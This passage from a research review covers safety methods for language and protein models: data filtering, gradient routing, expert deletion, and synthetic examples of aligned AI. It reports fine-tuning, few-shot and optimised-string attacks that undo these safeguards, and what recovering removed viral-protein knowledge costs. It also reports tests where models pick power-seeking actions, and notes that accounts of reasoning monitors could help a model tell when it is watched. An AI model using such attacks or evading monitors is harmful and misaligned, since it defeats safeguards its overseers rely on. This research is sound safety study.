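The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the filtered models used the saved compute to train on more general text. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and damaged neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did. But the weak filter removed nearly as much and damaged those subjects far less than masking, so a developer would need to place a high value on the small extra reduction in biology knowledge to prefer masking here. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare the models over whole training runs.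 In that comparison, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model at any given loss on non-biology text.

Masking resisted adversarial fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. The team trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after weak filtering, and 350 after either strict filtering or masking. The 350 steps used 92 million biology tokens, about two thirds as many as the pretraining set contained.

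Masking had slightly weakened the model in general, so the team also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general loss. In this comparison, masking did about as well as weak filtering. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the removal was superficial.

### Why unlabelled text may end up in the same weights

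Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing limits what the general weights learn from harmful text that the classifier misses. They call this effect absorption:

1. Labelled examples create features in the designated weights that are useful for the whole topic.
2. These features also help the model predict unlabelled text on the topic, which reduces its errors there.
3. With smaller errors to correct, the general weights learn less from that text.

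In the two-weight example, once d has reached 3, an unlabelled occurrence of the flagged word pushes its logit up by only 0.05. In a filtered model, which has not learned the word, the same occurrence would push it up by 0.5. The general weight therefore learns about a tenth as much from text the classifier missed.

Absorption works only if the designated weights are active when the model processes unlabelled text. That would explain why Cloud and colleagues saw none with DEMix, an older method that gives each type of text its own expert network and uses only one expert per layer at a time.

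The best evidence for absorption comes from an experiment in which Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the second number divided by the first "leakage", and here it was about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

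The true leakage may be higher than measured. Deleting weights can make the relevant words extremely improbable, which raises the loss even if the remaining weights still encode much about how to use them. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results by adjusting the output logits, but they omitted the correction from the leakage measurements to simplify comparisons between model sizes.

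The team also measured which weights unlabelled text would update. Spanish text produced much larger updates to the designated weights than English text did, as absorption predicts, but both languages produced updates of similar size to the general weights. The model had already been trained on perfectly labelled data, so the test shows what happens once the designated weights hold the knowledge, not whether the knowledge would end up there if the labels were incomplete.

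Spanish is also an easy case because nearly all its words differ from English ones. The unlabelled passages were a random sample, whereas a real classifier's misses tend to follow a pattern. The virology test gives some evidence that absorption extends beyond the labelled examples. When Cloud and colleagues excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement, the loss on hazardous biology was still 0.17 higher than before deletion, almost the same increase as with them included.

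Shilov and colleagues also varied how often their simulated classifier missed Spanish or flagged English by mistake. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering at most settings where the classifier missed some of it, but usually made the model slightly worse at English. Filtering removed as much Spanish as masking only when the classifier caught all the Spanish text.

### Several removable modules in one model

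*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several topics at once. The company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, developed the method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). It adds a small module for each topic to the MLP in every layer. Training on virology text, for example, activates the general weights and the virology module, and always updates the module. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the model works well whichever modules are present.

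Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text, but in the main experiment they were frozen only about half the time. Letting these weights learn from more of this text makes the full model better at the topic but separates the knowledge less cleanly.

That experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The team measured performance by the compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means a model does as well as one trained normally on everything.

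The team compared five versions of the GRAM model, one with no modules and four with a single module each, against five models trained separately on data filtered to match. GRAM achieved similar ratios on general, retained and removed text, using a fifth of the training compute. In an earlier test on children's stories, the ratio for retained topics was 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering.

GRAM did much better than filtering when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels. They treated the unlabelled text as general when filtering, and activated and updated the whole network on it when training with GRAM. After deletion, the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. This is consistent with absorption, though they say they have not tested that explanation directly. In a blog post about the work, they list non-random label errors as future work.

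A simpler way to make several versions of a model is to pretrain it on filtered data, freeze it, and then train a small set of extra weights, known as a LoRA adapter, on each dual-use topic. This worked about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete, but no better than filtering when half of them were missing. Combining several adapters also made the model worse at every topic. GRAM's modules, however, worked well together, so its four modules allow 16 versions of the model.

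The team then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on removed topics, whether the team used filtering, GRAM or LoRA. But the larger models were still better at those topics than the smaller ones. They also recovered less under adversarial fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning used about 0.5 million tokens at every size, so it became weaker relative to pretraining as the models grew. O'Brien and colleagues' attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as many tokens.

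The evidence is weakest for the largest models, because the team trained only one model per method at 2 billion parameters and above. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on retained virology was unexpectedly high. The team attributes this to its training settings and marks a lower value on the graph as its guess at the correct result.

These results all measure how well models predict text, not what they could help someone do. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation. Anthropic calls the results preliminary. GRAM has not been used in any production model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named GRAM among the promising ways to make open-weight models safer, according to *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from AE Studio, the company behind the method.

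### Moving knowledge that a model already has

GRAM and selective gradient masking both require pretraining a new model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. Each layer in these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three open-weight models in the study, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

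Their method, REX, has four steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. Add a copy of each, and weaken the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the original ones, with the new ones switched off. Two extra losses teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
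3. Delete the new experts and use RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.
4. Put the new experts back for instruction tuning, then delete them again before release.

The table shows Qwen3.5's results on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which the team had removed the life-science material.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
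|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | – |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Same, but with the new experts put back during fine-tuning and deleted afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Deleting the experts removed only about a third of the model's above-chance knowledge. RMU suppressed most of the rest, but fine-tuning then brought the score back to 63.0%, almost the same as after deletion alone. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, scoring 64.3% after deletion alone and 64.6% after deletion, RMU and fine-tuning. In both models, fine-tuning on harmless data therefore seems to have undone RMU but not the deletion. Gemma 4, the third model, kept more of the suppression.

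The small increase in REX's score that Jin and colleagues emphasise, from 32.4% to 42.8%, applies only when the developer does the fine-tuning, with the new experts in place to absorb what the model learns about biology. Someone who downloads the public model does not have those experts, so the increase to 63.0% is a better guide to what ordinary fine-tuning could restore. An attacker with biology papers could probably recover more. The results were better for cybersecurity, where Qwen3.5 scored 57.6% originally, 28.2% after deletion and RMU, and 35.9% after the stripped model was fine-tuned.

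The method also harms neighbouring subjects. Qwen3.5's MMLU score fell by 5.2 points, from 82.4% in the original model to 77.2% after the new experts were deleted. The study's summary gives a change of less than 3 points, but that compares the stripped model with the version that still has the new experts. Much of the damage was in biology and health. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on those subjects after deletion and RMU, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone.

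REX is more successful at producing a full version of the model for authorised users. Putting the new experts back raised the stripped Qwen3.5's score on hazardous biology from 32.4% to 80.8%, so anyone who holds those experts can still get the knowledge.

### Is one run for two models worth it?

The saving depends on whether the full model is useful before deletion. In the configuration that removed the most biology, selective gradient masking did not produce a useful full model. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85% before deletion, because the few designated weights learned the subject inefficiently. Shilov and colleagues then designated more neurons and let flagged text update some of the shared weights. This reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, but it also reduced the penalty after deletion to 88%, below the 95% that weak filtering achieved.

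GRAM comes closer to giving a developer both models. It used the same training compute as an ordinary model, and each active module added at most 10% to the active parameters in the MLP layers. But Roland and colleagues expect that building it into a production system would take significant effort, and that developers may prefer to avoid the complexity.

A developer who needs only a restricted model and has a reliable classifier is therefore better off with filtering. If vetted users also need the removed knowledge, adding adapters to a filtered model is simpler than GRAM and works about as well for one topic at a time. Gradient routing makes the most sense when the classifier is likely to miss a lot of harmful text, or when users need many different combinations of topics.

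The protection also depends on deleting the designated weights before anyone else can get them. A company that serves the model both with and without those weights has to store the full version, and a thief who copies it gets them too. Deletion does not stop the restricted model from using facts supplied in a prompt, a weakness that Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share with filtering.

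No choice of mask solves the problem of dual-use knowledge. Cloud and colleagues hope routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but they accept that removing one ability may necessarily weaken others that depend on it.

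## Does a model need to have read harmful text to behave well?

A model can behave well without having read much harmful text, but filtering out nearly all of it can make the model harder to correct in post-training. The safe-only models of Maini and colleagues and of Sam and colleagues suggest this, since both were unusually willing to comply with harmful requests. One explanation is that a behaviour is hard to suppress in post-training if the model barely recognises it. The evidence concerns behaviour, mostly toxicity, so it doesn't justify letting a model read about weapons.

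### What early toxicity filters cost

Researchers knew by 2021 that toxicity filters have side effects. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a public collection of cleaned web text, after removing every document whose toxicity score from Perspective API exceeded a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.

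That filter did reduce toxic output. The share of harmless openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples fell from 44% to 17%. The share for toxic openings fell from 87% to 41%.

However, the filtered model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. On harmless text, loss rose more for sentences about actresses than for sentences about male actors, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar harm from detoxification methods and traced it to misleading correlations in toxicity datasets.

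Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the models' output. After strong detoxification, Perspective still rated some passages as very likely toxic, but the human raters judged most of these harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's passages that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Lowering the automatic score further might therefore have removed harmless mentions of gay people without making the model any less abusive.

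The filter made the model slightly worse at recognising toxicity too. A classifier using the model's internal representations had an F1 of 0.78 with ordinary training and 0.73 with the strictest filter. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) presents this as a choice for developers between a model that is good at identifying toxic text and one that seldom generates it. It also reports that fine-tuning reduces but does not eliminate the effects of content filters.

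### Why recognising toxicity might help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that the choice of whether to filter out toxic text looks different when models are compared after post-training. A base model trained on more toxic text will produce more of it. But if the model also represents toxicity more clearly, developers may find toxic output easier to suppress, and the finished model may be less toxic than one trained on clean text.

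The argument depends on how a network stores concepts. Researchers often treat a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of the model's internal activations. A model usually has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure a feature's overlap as

overlap of feature i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v is a vector of length 1 that points in the feature's direction. An overlap of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to every other one, and 1 means that it shares a line with another feature.

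Suppose, for illustration, that the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for religion. If a developer shifts the activations one unit along the toxicity direction, the activations also move 0.8 units along the religion direction, and the model may get worse at discussing religion. With an overlap of 0.2, this unintended shift would be a quarter as large.

To test whether the amount of training data affects how much features overlap, the team trained toy transformers with only four dimensions on 12 features, each a distinct sequence of symbols. Three random processes generated four sequences each. The team varied how often one process contributed to the data and trained 10 models at each setting. When that process was rare, its features overlapped heavily with others. As it became more common, their overlap fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

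More data therefore brought the representation of underrepresented features up to the level of the others, but did not give them their own directions. Extending this result to toxicity is an analogy. It assumes that toxicity is an underrepresented feature in a model trained on clean web text, which the toy experiment cannot test.

### Mixing 4chan into clean text

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of OLMo 1B on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose posts they treat as almost entirely toxic. They trained two models at each toxic share from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of clean text fixed so that a loss of clean text could not explain any harm, and the total therefore grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens.

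The toxic text had little effect on general ability. Models trained on the same number of tokens all scored between 31.2% and 32.8% on MMLU. The models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of toxic text rose.

The team then checked whether the improvement was visible inside the models. It trained a linear probe on each attention head to tell toxic statements from harmless ones, using ToxiGen, a dataset that includes toxic statements about 13 demographic groups. The average probe was only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% toxic data than in the clean one. But the model trained with toxic data had more heads with unusually accurate probes, which matter for the steering method the team used next.

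The method, called inference-time intervention, leaves the weights alone and works while the model generates text:

1. Find the direction in each attention head's activations that separates toxic text from harmless text.
2. Pick the 30 heads, out of 384, that separate the two best.
3. At every token, shift the activations of those heads away from toxicity. A strength setting determines how far.

The table compares the clean models with those trained with 10% toxic data. Perspective scored each model's output from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts from each dataset. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model in general.

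| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

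Without steering, the toxic data made the output considerably more toxic. But at every steering strength, the models trained on 4chan data were less toxic than those trained without it.

Comparing rows with the same steering strength somewhat overstates the benefit of the toxic data, because strong steering damages the models pretrained on it more. Their loss rises to 3.23, an 84% increase in perplexity, compared with a 32% increase for the clean models. Comparing rows with similar losses is fairer. Medium steering after toxic pretraining and strong steering after clean pretraining both give a loss of nearly 2.9. At that loss, the models pretrained on toxic data do much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The team trained its probes on ToxiGen, which may partly explain the difference.

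### Does it work with ordinary post-training?

Developers seldom rely on steering, so results with more common methods matter more. Li and colleagues found that a written instruction to avoid toxic content reduced toxicity more in the models trained with 10% toxic data than in the clean ones. The toxic data improved the results of supervised fine-tuning on example conversations only slightly, lowering the ToxiGen score from 39.3 to 37.6.

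Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, benefited much more from the toxic data. After DPO, the clean models scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on *RealToxicityPrompts*. The models with 10% toxic data scored 27.5 and 13.0, and their loss was only 0.02 higher. This is better evidence for the argument than the steering results, because DPO is a standard method, the improvement appears on both sets of prompts, and general ability is almost unchanged.

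The benefit peaked at around 10% toxic data. Beyond that, steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean models. With DPO, 10% and 15% gave similar results, and 20% was worse. Li and colleagues expect the best share to depend on the model and the corpus, and advise developers to find it by experiment.

Few developers would need to add 4chan data to have some toxic text in their training set. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic, compared with 0.6% in C4. An unfiltered corpus may therefore already be close to the 5% level at which, in the newer study, DPO worked noticeably better than with clean data. This makes the experiment a stronger argument against removing nearly all toxic text than for adding more.

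Even that argument has some evidence against it. The older study also steered its models, using the classifier that read their internal representations. On toxic openings, steering reduced the share with a toxic continuation from 87% to 76% in the unfiltered model, and from 41% to 37% in the strictly filtered one. On harmless openings, it cut the share by nearly half in both models. The filtered model recognised toxicity less well, but steering worked about as well on it, and its output remained much less toxic. Both models had read C4, which contains little toxic text, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from larger amounts of toxic text.

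The claim that toxic data protects against jailbreaks is even weaker. Li and colleagues attacked their models with optimised strings and 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% of the time on the model with 10% toxic data. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. The 7.5-point gap amounts to 15 requests, which chance could explain, and strong steering damaged the model with toxic data more than any other setting did.

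Open-weight models also carry a risk, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the steering and get a model more toxic than if the developer had used clean data. Loss masking may be a safer way to expose a model to some toxic text.

### Attacking a model filtered for harmful text

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering for general harmfulness makes a model harder to attack. They took two instruction-tuned models with 1.7 billion parameters from Maini and colleagues, one of them pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The two performed about equally well on general benchmarks. The team attacked each model in several ways, then gave it 250 new harmful requests. GPT-4o graded the responses on whether the model tried to comply and how well it succeeded.

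In the fine-tuning attacks, the team trained the models on 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, going through the set five times (1,218 steps). The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one on average. In the few-shot attacks, the team put examples of such pairs in the prompt, and the filtered model was substantially more vulnerable.

Both models were fairly resistant to two other kinds of attack, optimised strings and altered activations. Circuit-breaking, which disrupts a finished model's activations on harmful text, protected them well. The team also tried fine-tuning the models on incompetent answers to harmful requests, hoping they would comply but give useless help, and this mostly failed.

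The test used only one pair of small models, and the team warns against assuming that large ones would behave the same way. It is also unclear from the test why the filtered model was so easily led by examples. Perhaps a model that has seen few harmful requests is less likely to treat them differently from any other pattern in a prompt, but nobody has tested this.

### Precise knowledge and general behaviour

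These results seem to conflict with the same team's success in biology, where filtering withstood far more fine-tuning than earlier safeguards had. O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing precise facts, which a filter can remove by dropping a small subset of documents, from tendencies, which can emerge from many kinds of text.

A model that has never read which mutation makes a virus spread more easily will have trouble working it out, but a model that has read no abuse can still learn what people find hurtful from novels and news reports. Filtering out abusive documents leaves most of that understanding in place, but it removes many of the examples that would help the model recognise abuse.

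This hypothesis would explain why Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found drawbacks to filtering. Both groups had speculated that a model sometimes needs to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for behaviour but not for knowledge. They cite their own biology results and work by Lee and colleagues, who reached similar conclusions using distillation (training one model to imitate another).

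The evidence is consistent with the hypothesis, but other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, while the models in the harmful-request test had 1.7 billion parameters and were instruction-tuned. The biology filter also targeted the vocabulary of one narrow field, which is easier than recognising every kind of harm, as the other filter had to do. A better experiment would apply the two kinds of filter, with similar accuracy, to otherwise identical models and attack those models in the same way.

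The hypothesis also needs to be narrower than "filtering doesn't work on behaviour", because filters clearly reduced toxic output in experiments by Korbak and colleagues, Prabhumoye and colleagues, and Welbl and colleagues. But filters have not yet provided protection that lasts when someone tries to undo it. Skills such as hacking fall somewhere between knowledge and behaviour.

### Stories about misbehaving AI

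Developers might also filter discussion of AI itself. Pretraining data includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Some researchers worry that a model will imitate these accounts when a prompt tells it that it is an AI, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

Researchers at Geodesic Research and several other institutions tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a misaligned one that would help an AI keep or gain power. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the misaligned action, so random guessing would score 50%.

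To build the filtered dataset, the team removed documents that contained terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "kills". The filter flagged 9.30% of pretraining documents. For other models, the team left the data unfiltered and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. These included news articles, lectures and film summaries that showed AI systems choosing either the good or the bad action.

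The table gives misalignment rates for the main versions. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. "At the end" means the team added the documents only during an extra billion tokens of training, half of them synthetic. The figures after post-training are for the covered scenarios, without a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model).

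| Training data | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad examples at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good examples at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Filtered, good examples throughout | 4% | 4% | 16% |

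Filtering made the base model choose the misaligned action less often. But the filter also removed a lot of neutral writing about AI, including documents that only mentioned an AI company, so the experiment does not show that removing the frightening stories caused the difference. On personality questionnaires, the filtered model's answers were closer to random, and the team suspects that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

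The added bad examples give clearer evidence that such text can cause misalignment, though the effect depends on when it appears in training. Examples spread throughout training raised the misalignment rate by six points on the covered scenarios and did not change it on the others. Similar text at the end of training raised both rates by nearly 30 points.

Adding good examples worked far better than filtering. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option, understands its appeal and rejects it. So the model still reads about misbehaviour, but alongside reasons against it, as in Maini and colleagues' rewritten web pages, which explained the dangers of the material they described. If that is why these documents work, the context around harmful material matters more than the amount the model reads.

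### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. This removed most of the benefit of filtering, shrinking the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14 points to four, or to six with a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples throughout still led the unfiltered one by more than 20 points, with or without that prompt.

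The model with bad examples throughout its training also ended up less misaligned than either the filtered or the unfiltered model. The team suggests that Li and colleagues' explanation for toxicity applies here too: early exposure makes a behaviour easier for post-training to target. The result would support that explanation for a different kind of behaviour, but the team trained only one model per version, and its error estimates cover changes in question wording but not differences between training runs. Part of the improvement also appeared before post-training, early in midtraining, and the team could not explain it.

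Good examples modestly reduced ability. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the examples appeared throughout training and to 47% when they appeared only late. Since adding them late kept most of the benefit, a developer could add them to an existing base model without repeating all of pretraining.

The improvement also persisted after harmless fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. But when the team fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful data (bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports), all of them became broadly misaligned, and no version was consistently more resistant. Adding good examples changes how a model tends to behave, but it offers little protection against someone who fine-tunes the model to behave badly.

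It is also unclear how far the good behaviour extends beyond the test. The team generated an average of 2,815 good documents for each covered scenario. The low rate on textbook scenarios rules out simple memorisation, but those questions involve similar risks and the same two-choice format. Fiction about virtuous AI characters, which resembled the test much less, had a much weaker effect. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from using tools to complete a long task.

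Better post-training may have a similar effect. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, two more capable open models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, had misalignment rates of 8% and 13%, compared with 9% for the model with good examples throughout. The team acknowledges that its own post-training was weak on these particular risks, so the experiment shows that good examples help in that case, but not how much they would add to a leading developer's post-training.

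### Should developers filter out text about AI?

One objection to filtering out harmful text is that models need it as context. A model that has never read about reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how training awards points, may try it less often. But if the model finds such a flaw during reinforcement learning and earns a reward for exploiting it, it will know little about how people view that behaviour. It may then learn a broader lesson, such as that cheating is acceptable. Much of the information about which AI actions people consider harmful is in the text that the filter would remove.

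*Alignment Pretraining* cites research on inoculation prompting that supports this concern. The researchers found that giving a model explicit context for an unwanted behaviour during training can stop the behaviour from spreading to other situations.

The Geodesic team does not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. It thinks filtered models would understand AI much less well, making them less useful for safety research and for advising policymakers about AI's risks. Its results also give little reason to filter. When the training data already included good examples, adding filtering changed the misalignment rate after post-training from 13% to 16%, and from 9% to 7% with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt.

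The team makes an exception for some technical material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. These accounts could help the model work out when someone is watching. They contain precise knowledge found in only a small number of documents, and if O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering works best on this kind of text.

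## How cheaply can removed knowledge be put back?

An attacker who has a model's weights and suitable data can restore removed knowledge for less than $100 of computing. The clearest evidence comes from an October 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute of models that process protein sequences instead of text.

### Protein models trained without viruses

Developers already filter viruses out of the training data for some biological models, such as Evo 2 and ESM3-open, and they usually release the weights of such models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of filtering on ESM-2, a family of protein models, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and ESM-2 models learn by filling in hidden letters in such strings. The researchers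 trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data, on about 315 billion tokens each.

The filter needed no trained classifier, because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. The strictest version removed all viral proteins and any others with similar sequences, which together made up 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.1%.

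The team tested the models on three tasks: filling in hidden amino acids, predicting how mutations change a protein, and providing internal signals to a simple classifier that guessed which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. Filtering harmed the larger models' performance on all three tasks for viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, it barely affected the first two and slightly improved the third at some model sizes.

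The damage from filtering grew with model size because the filtered models improved more slowly on viral proteins than the unfiltered ones. The mutation test measures the correlation between a model's predictions and laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, this correlation rose by 0.196 on viral proteins without filtering, and by 0.071 when the filter removed all viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.23 with or without filtering.

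The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the added loss in the 3-billion-parameter model. The unfiltered models predicted retrovirus proteins best, so filtering had the most predictive ability to remove in that family. For the influenza family, the mutation correlation fell by only 0.018.

### The cost of recovery

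To simulate an attacker, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 434,907 of the removed viral proteins. They counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives results for the strictest filter. The added loss is an average over all viral proteins. The tokens and costs are for the group that took longest to recover, phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and unclassified viruses. The token counts are converted from the study's compute figures.

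| Parameters | Added loss on viral proteins | Fine-tuning tokens to recover | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | Under 0.13 billion | Under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.02 | Under 0.13 billion | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.09 | 0.26–0.39 billion | $1.0–1.5 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | 0.92–1.05 billion | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 0.79–1.31 billion | $47–79 |

The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU, or about $48 to $80 at an assumed price of $4 an hour. Restoring performance on more dangerous viruses cost much less. At 650 million parameters, it cost about $4 to $6 for human viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens, and at most $2 for other human-infecting viruses.

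The recovered models regained the ability to predict the effects of mutations as well as to fill in letters. In the largest model, restoring average mutation prediction cost about $16 to $24. The team then trained the recovered and unfiltered models on the same laboratory measurements, and their correlations on viral proteins ended up within 0.001 of each other. Fine-tuning on viral proteins did make the models slightly worse at non-viral ones.

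Some of the lost ability returned even without viral data. Training the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in viral mutation prediction. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model still trailed by 0.091, compared with 0.116 before. The non-viral data probably taught the models more about the task than about viruses.

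In the protein study, the team trained only one model per version and used one set of fine-tuning settings, so the exact amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge is uncertain. A better attack might need less. Scale AI, describing joint research on biological models such as Evo 2, also warns that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. The protein study has the advantage of unfiltered models for comparison. Without them, researchers could see that an attack improves a model but not whether it has restored everything the filter removed.

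### Why other studies give such different figures

O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. In *DETER*, a document-filtered model recovered after 0.10 million tokens. The first figure is about 3,000 times the second, but they measure different things.

O'Brien and colleagues ended their attack at 300 million tokens, when the filtered models were still well behind the unfiltered one in accuracy on questions about hazardous biology. Maiwald and colleagues treat 300 million tokens as the amount needed for full recovery, and say that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. Their estimate of about $50 for one fine-tuning run is reasonable, but the run produced only a partial recovery.

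The 0.10 million tokens were enough for a filtered model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, but that is a much easier target. Before the attack, the filtered model's loss on those papers was only 0.21 higher. Both models had learned mainly from educational web pages, so a few papers probably taught the filtered model a good deal about the format and phrasing of research articles. The unfiltered model did not get this extra training.

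The filtered 521-million-parameter model supports this explanation. When it reached this target, it was still much worse at medical questions than the unfiltered model, and the gap in their loss on those questions had grown from 1.37 before the attack to 1.54. A single model could therefore count as recovered after 0.1 million tokens by the standard in *DETER*, but still fall short after 300 million by O'Brien and colleagues' standard.

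The model's size and training length matter too. The model that O'Brien and colleagues attacked had nearly seven times as many parameters as the largest one in *DETER* and was pretrained on more than 25 times as much text. An unfiltered model learns more the longer it trains, so an attacker has more to restore to the filtered one. In the protein study, the strictest filter raised the loss of the 650-million-parameter model by 0.058 after a sixth of pretraining and by 0.147 at the end.

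The attacker's data and procedure also affect the result. The protein models were trained on sequences from the set that the filter had removed, while the medical models were trained on research papers instead of the removed web pages. Glarou and Jaggi also tried many learning rates, kept the one that gave the fastest recovery, and checked the model after every step of 40,960 tokens. Maiwald and colleagues used one learning rate and first checked after 131 million tokens, so their experiment could not have detected a recovery as fast as the one in *DETER*.

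Findings also differ on whether removed knowledge is harder to restore in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that recovery took a smaller share of pretraining compute as models grew, while the protein study found that it took a larger share. Much of the difference may come from the amount of pretraining data. In the token-filtering study, larger models were trained on more text, so the share would fall even if recovery took the same number of tokens at every size. The protein models were all trained on the same amount of data. Recovery clearly took more tokens as these models grew up to 650 million parameters, but the ranges for the two largest models overlap. The compute needed for recovery still rose, because larger models use more compute per token.

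### What does "20 times harder" mean?

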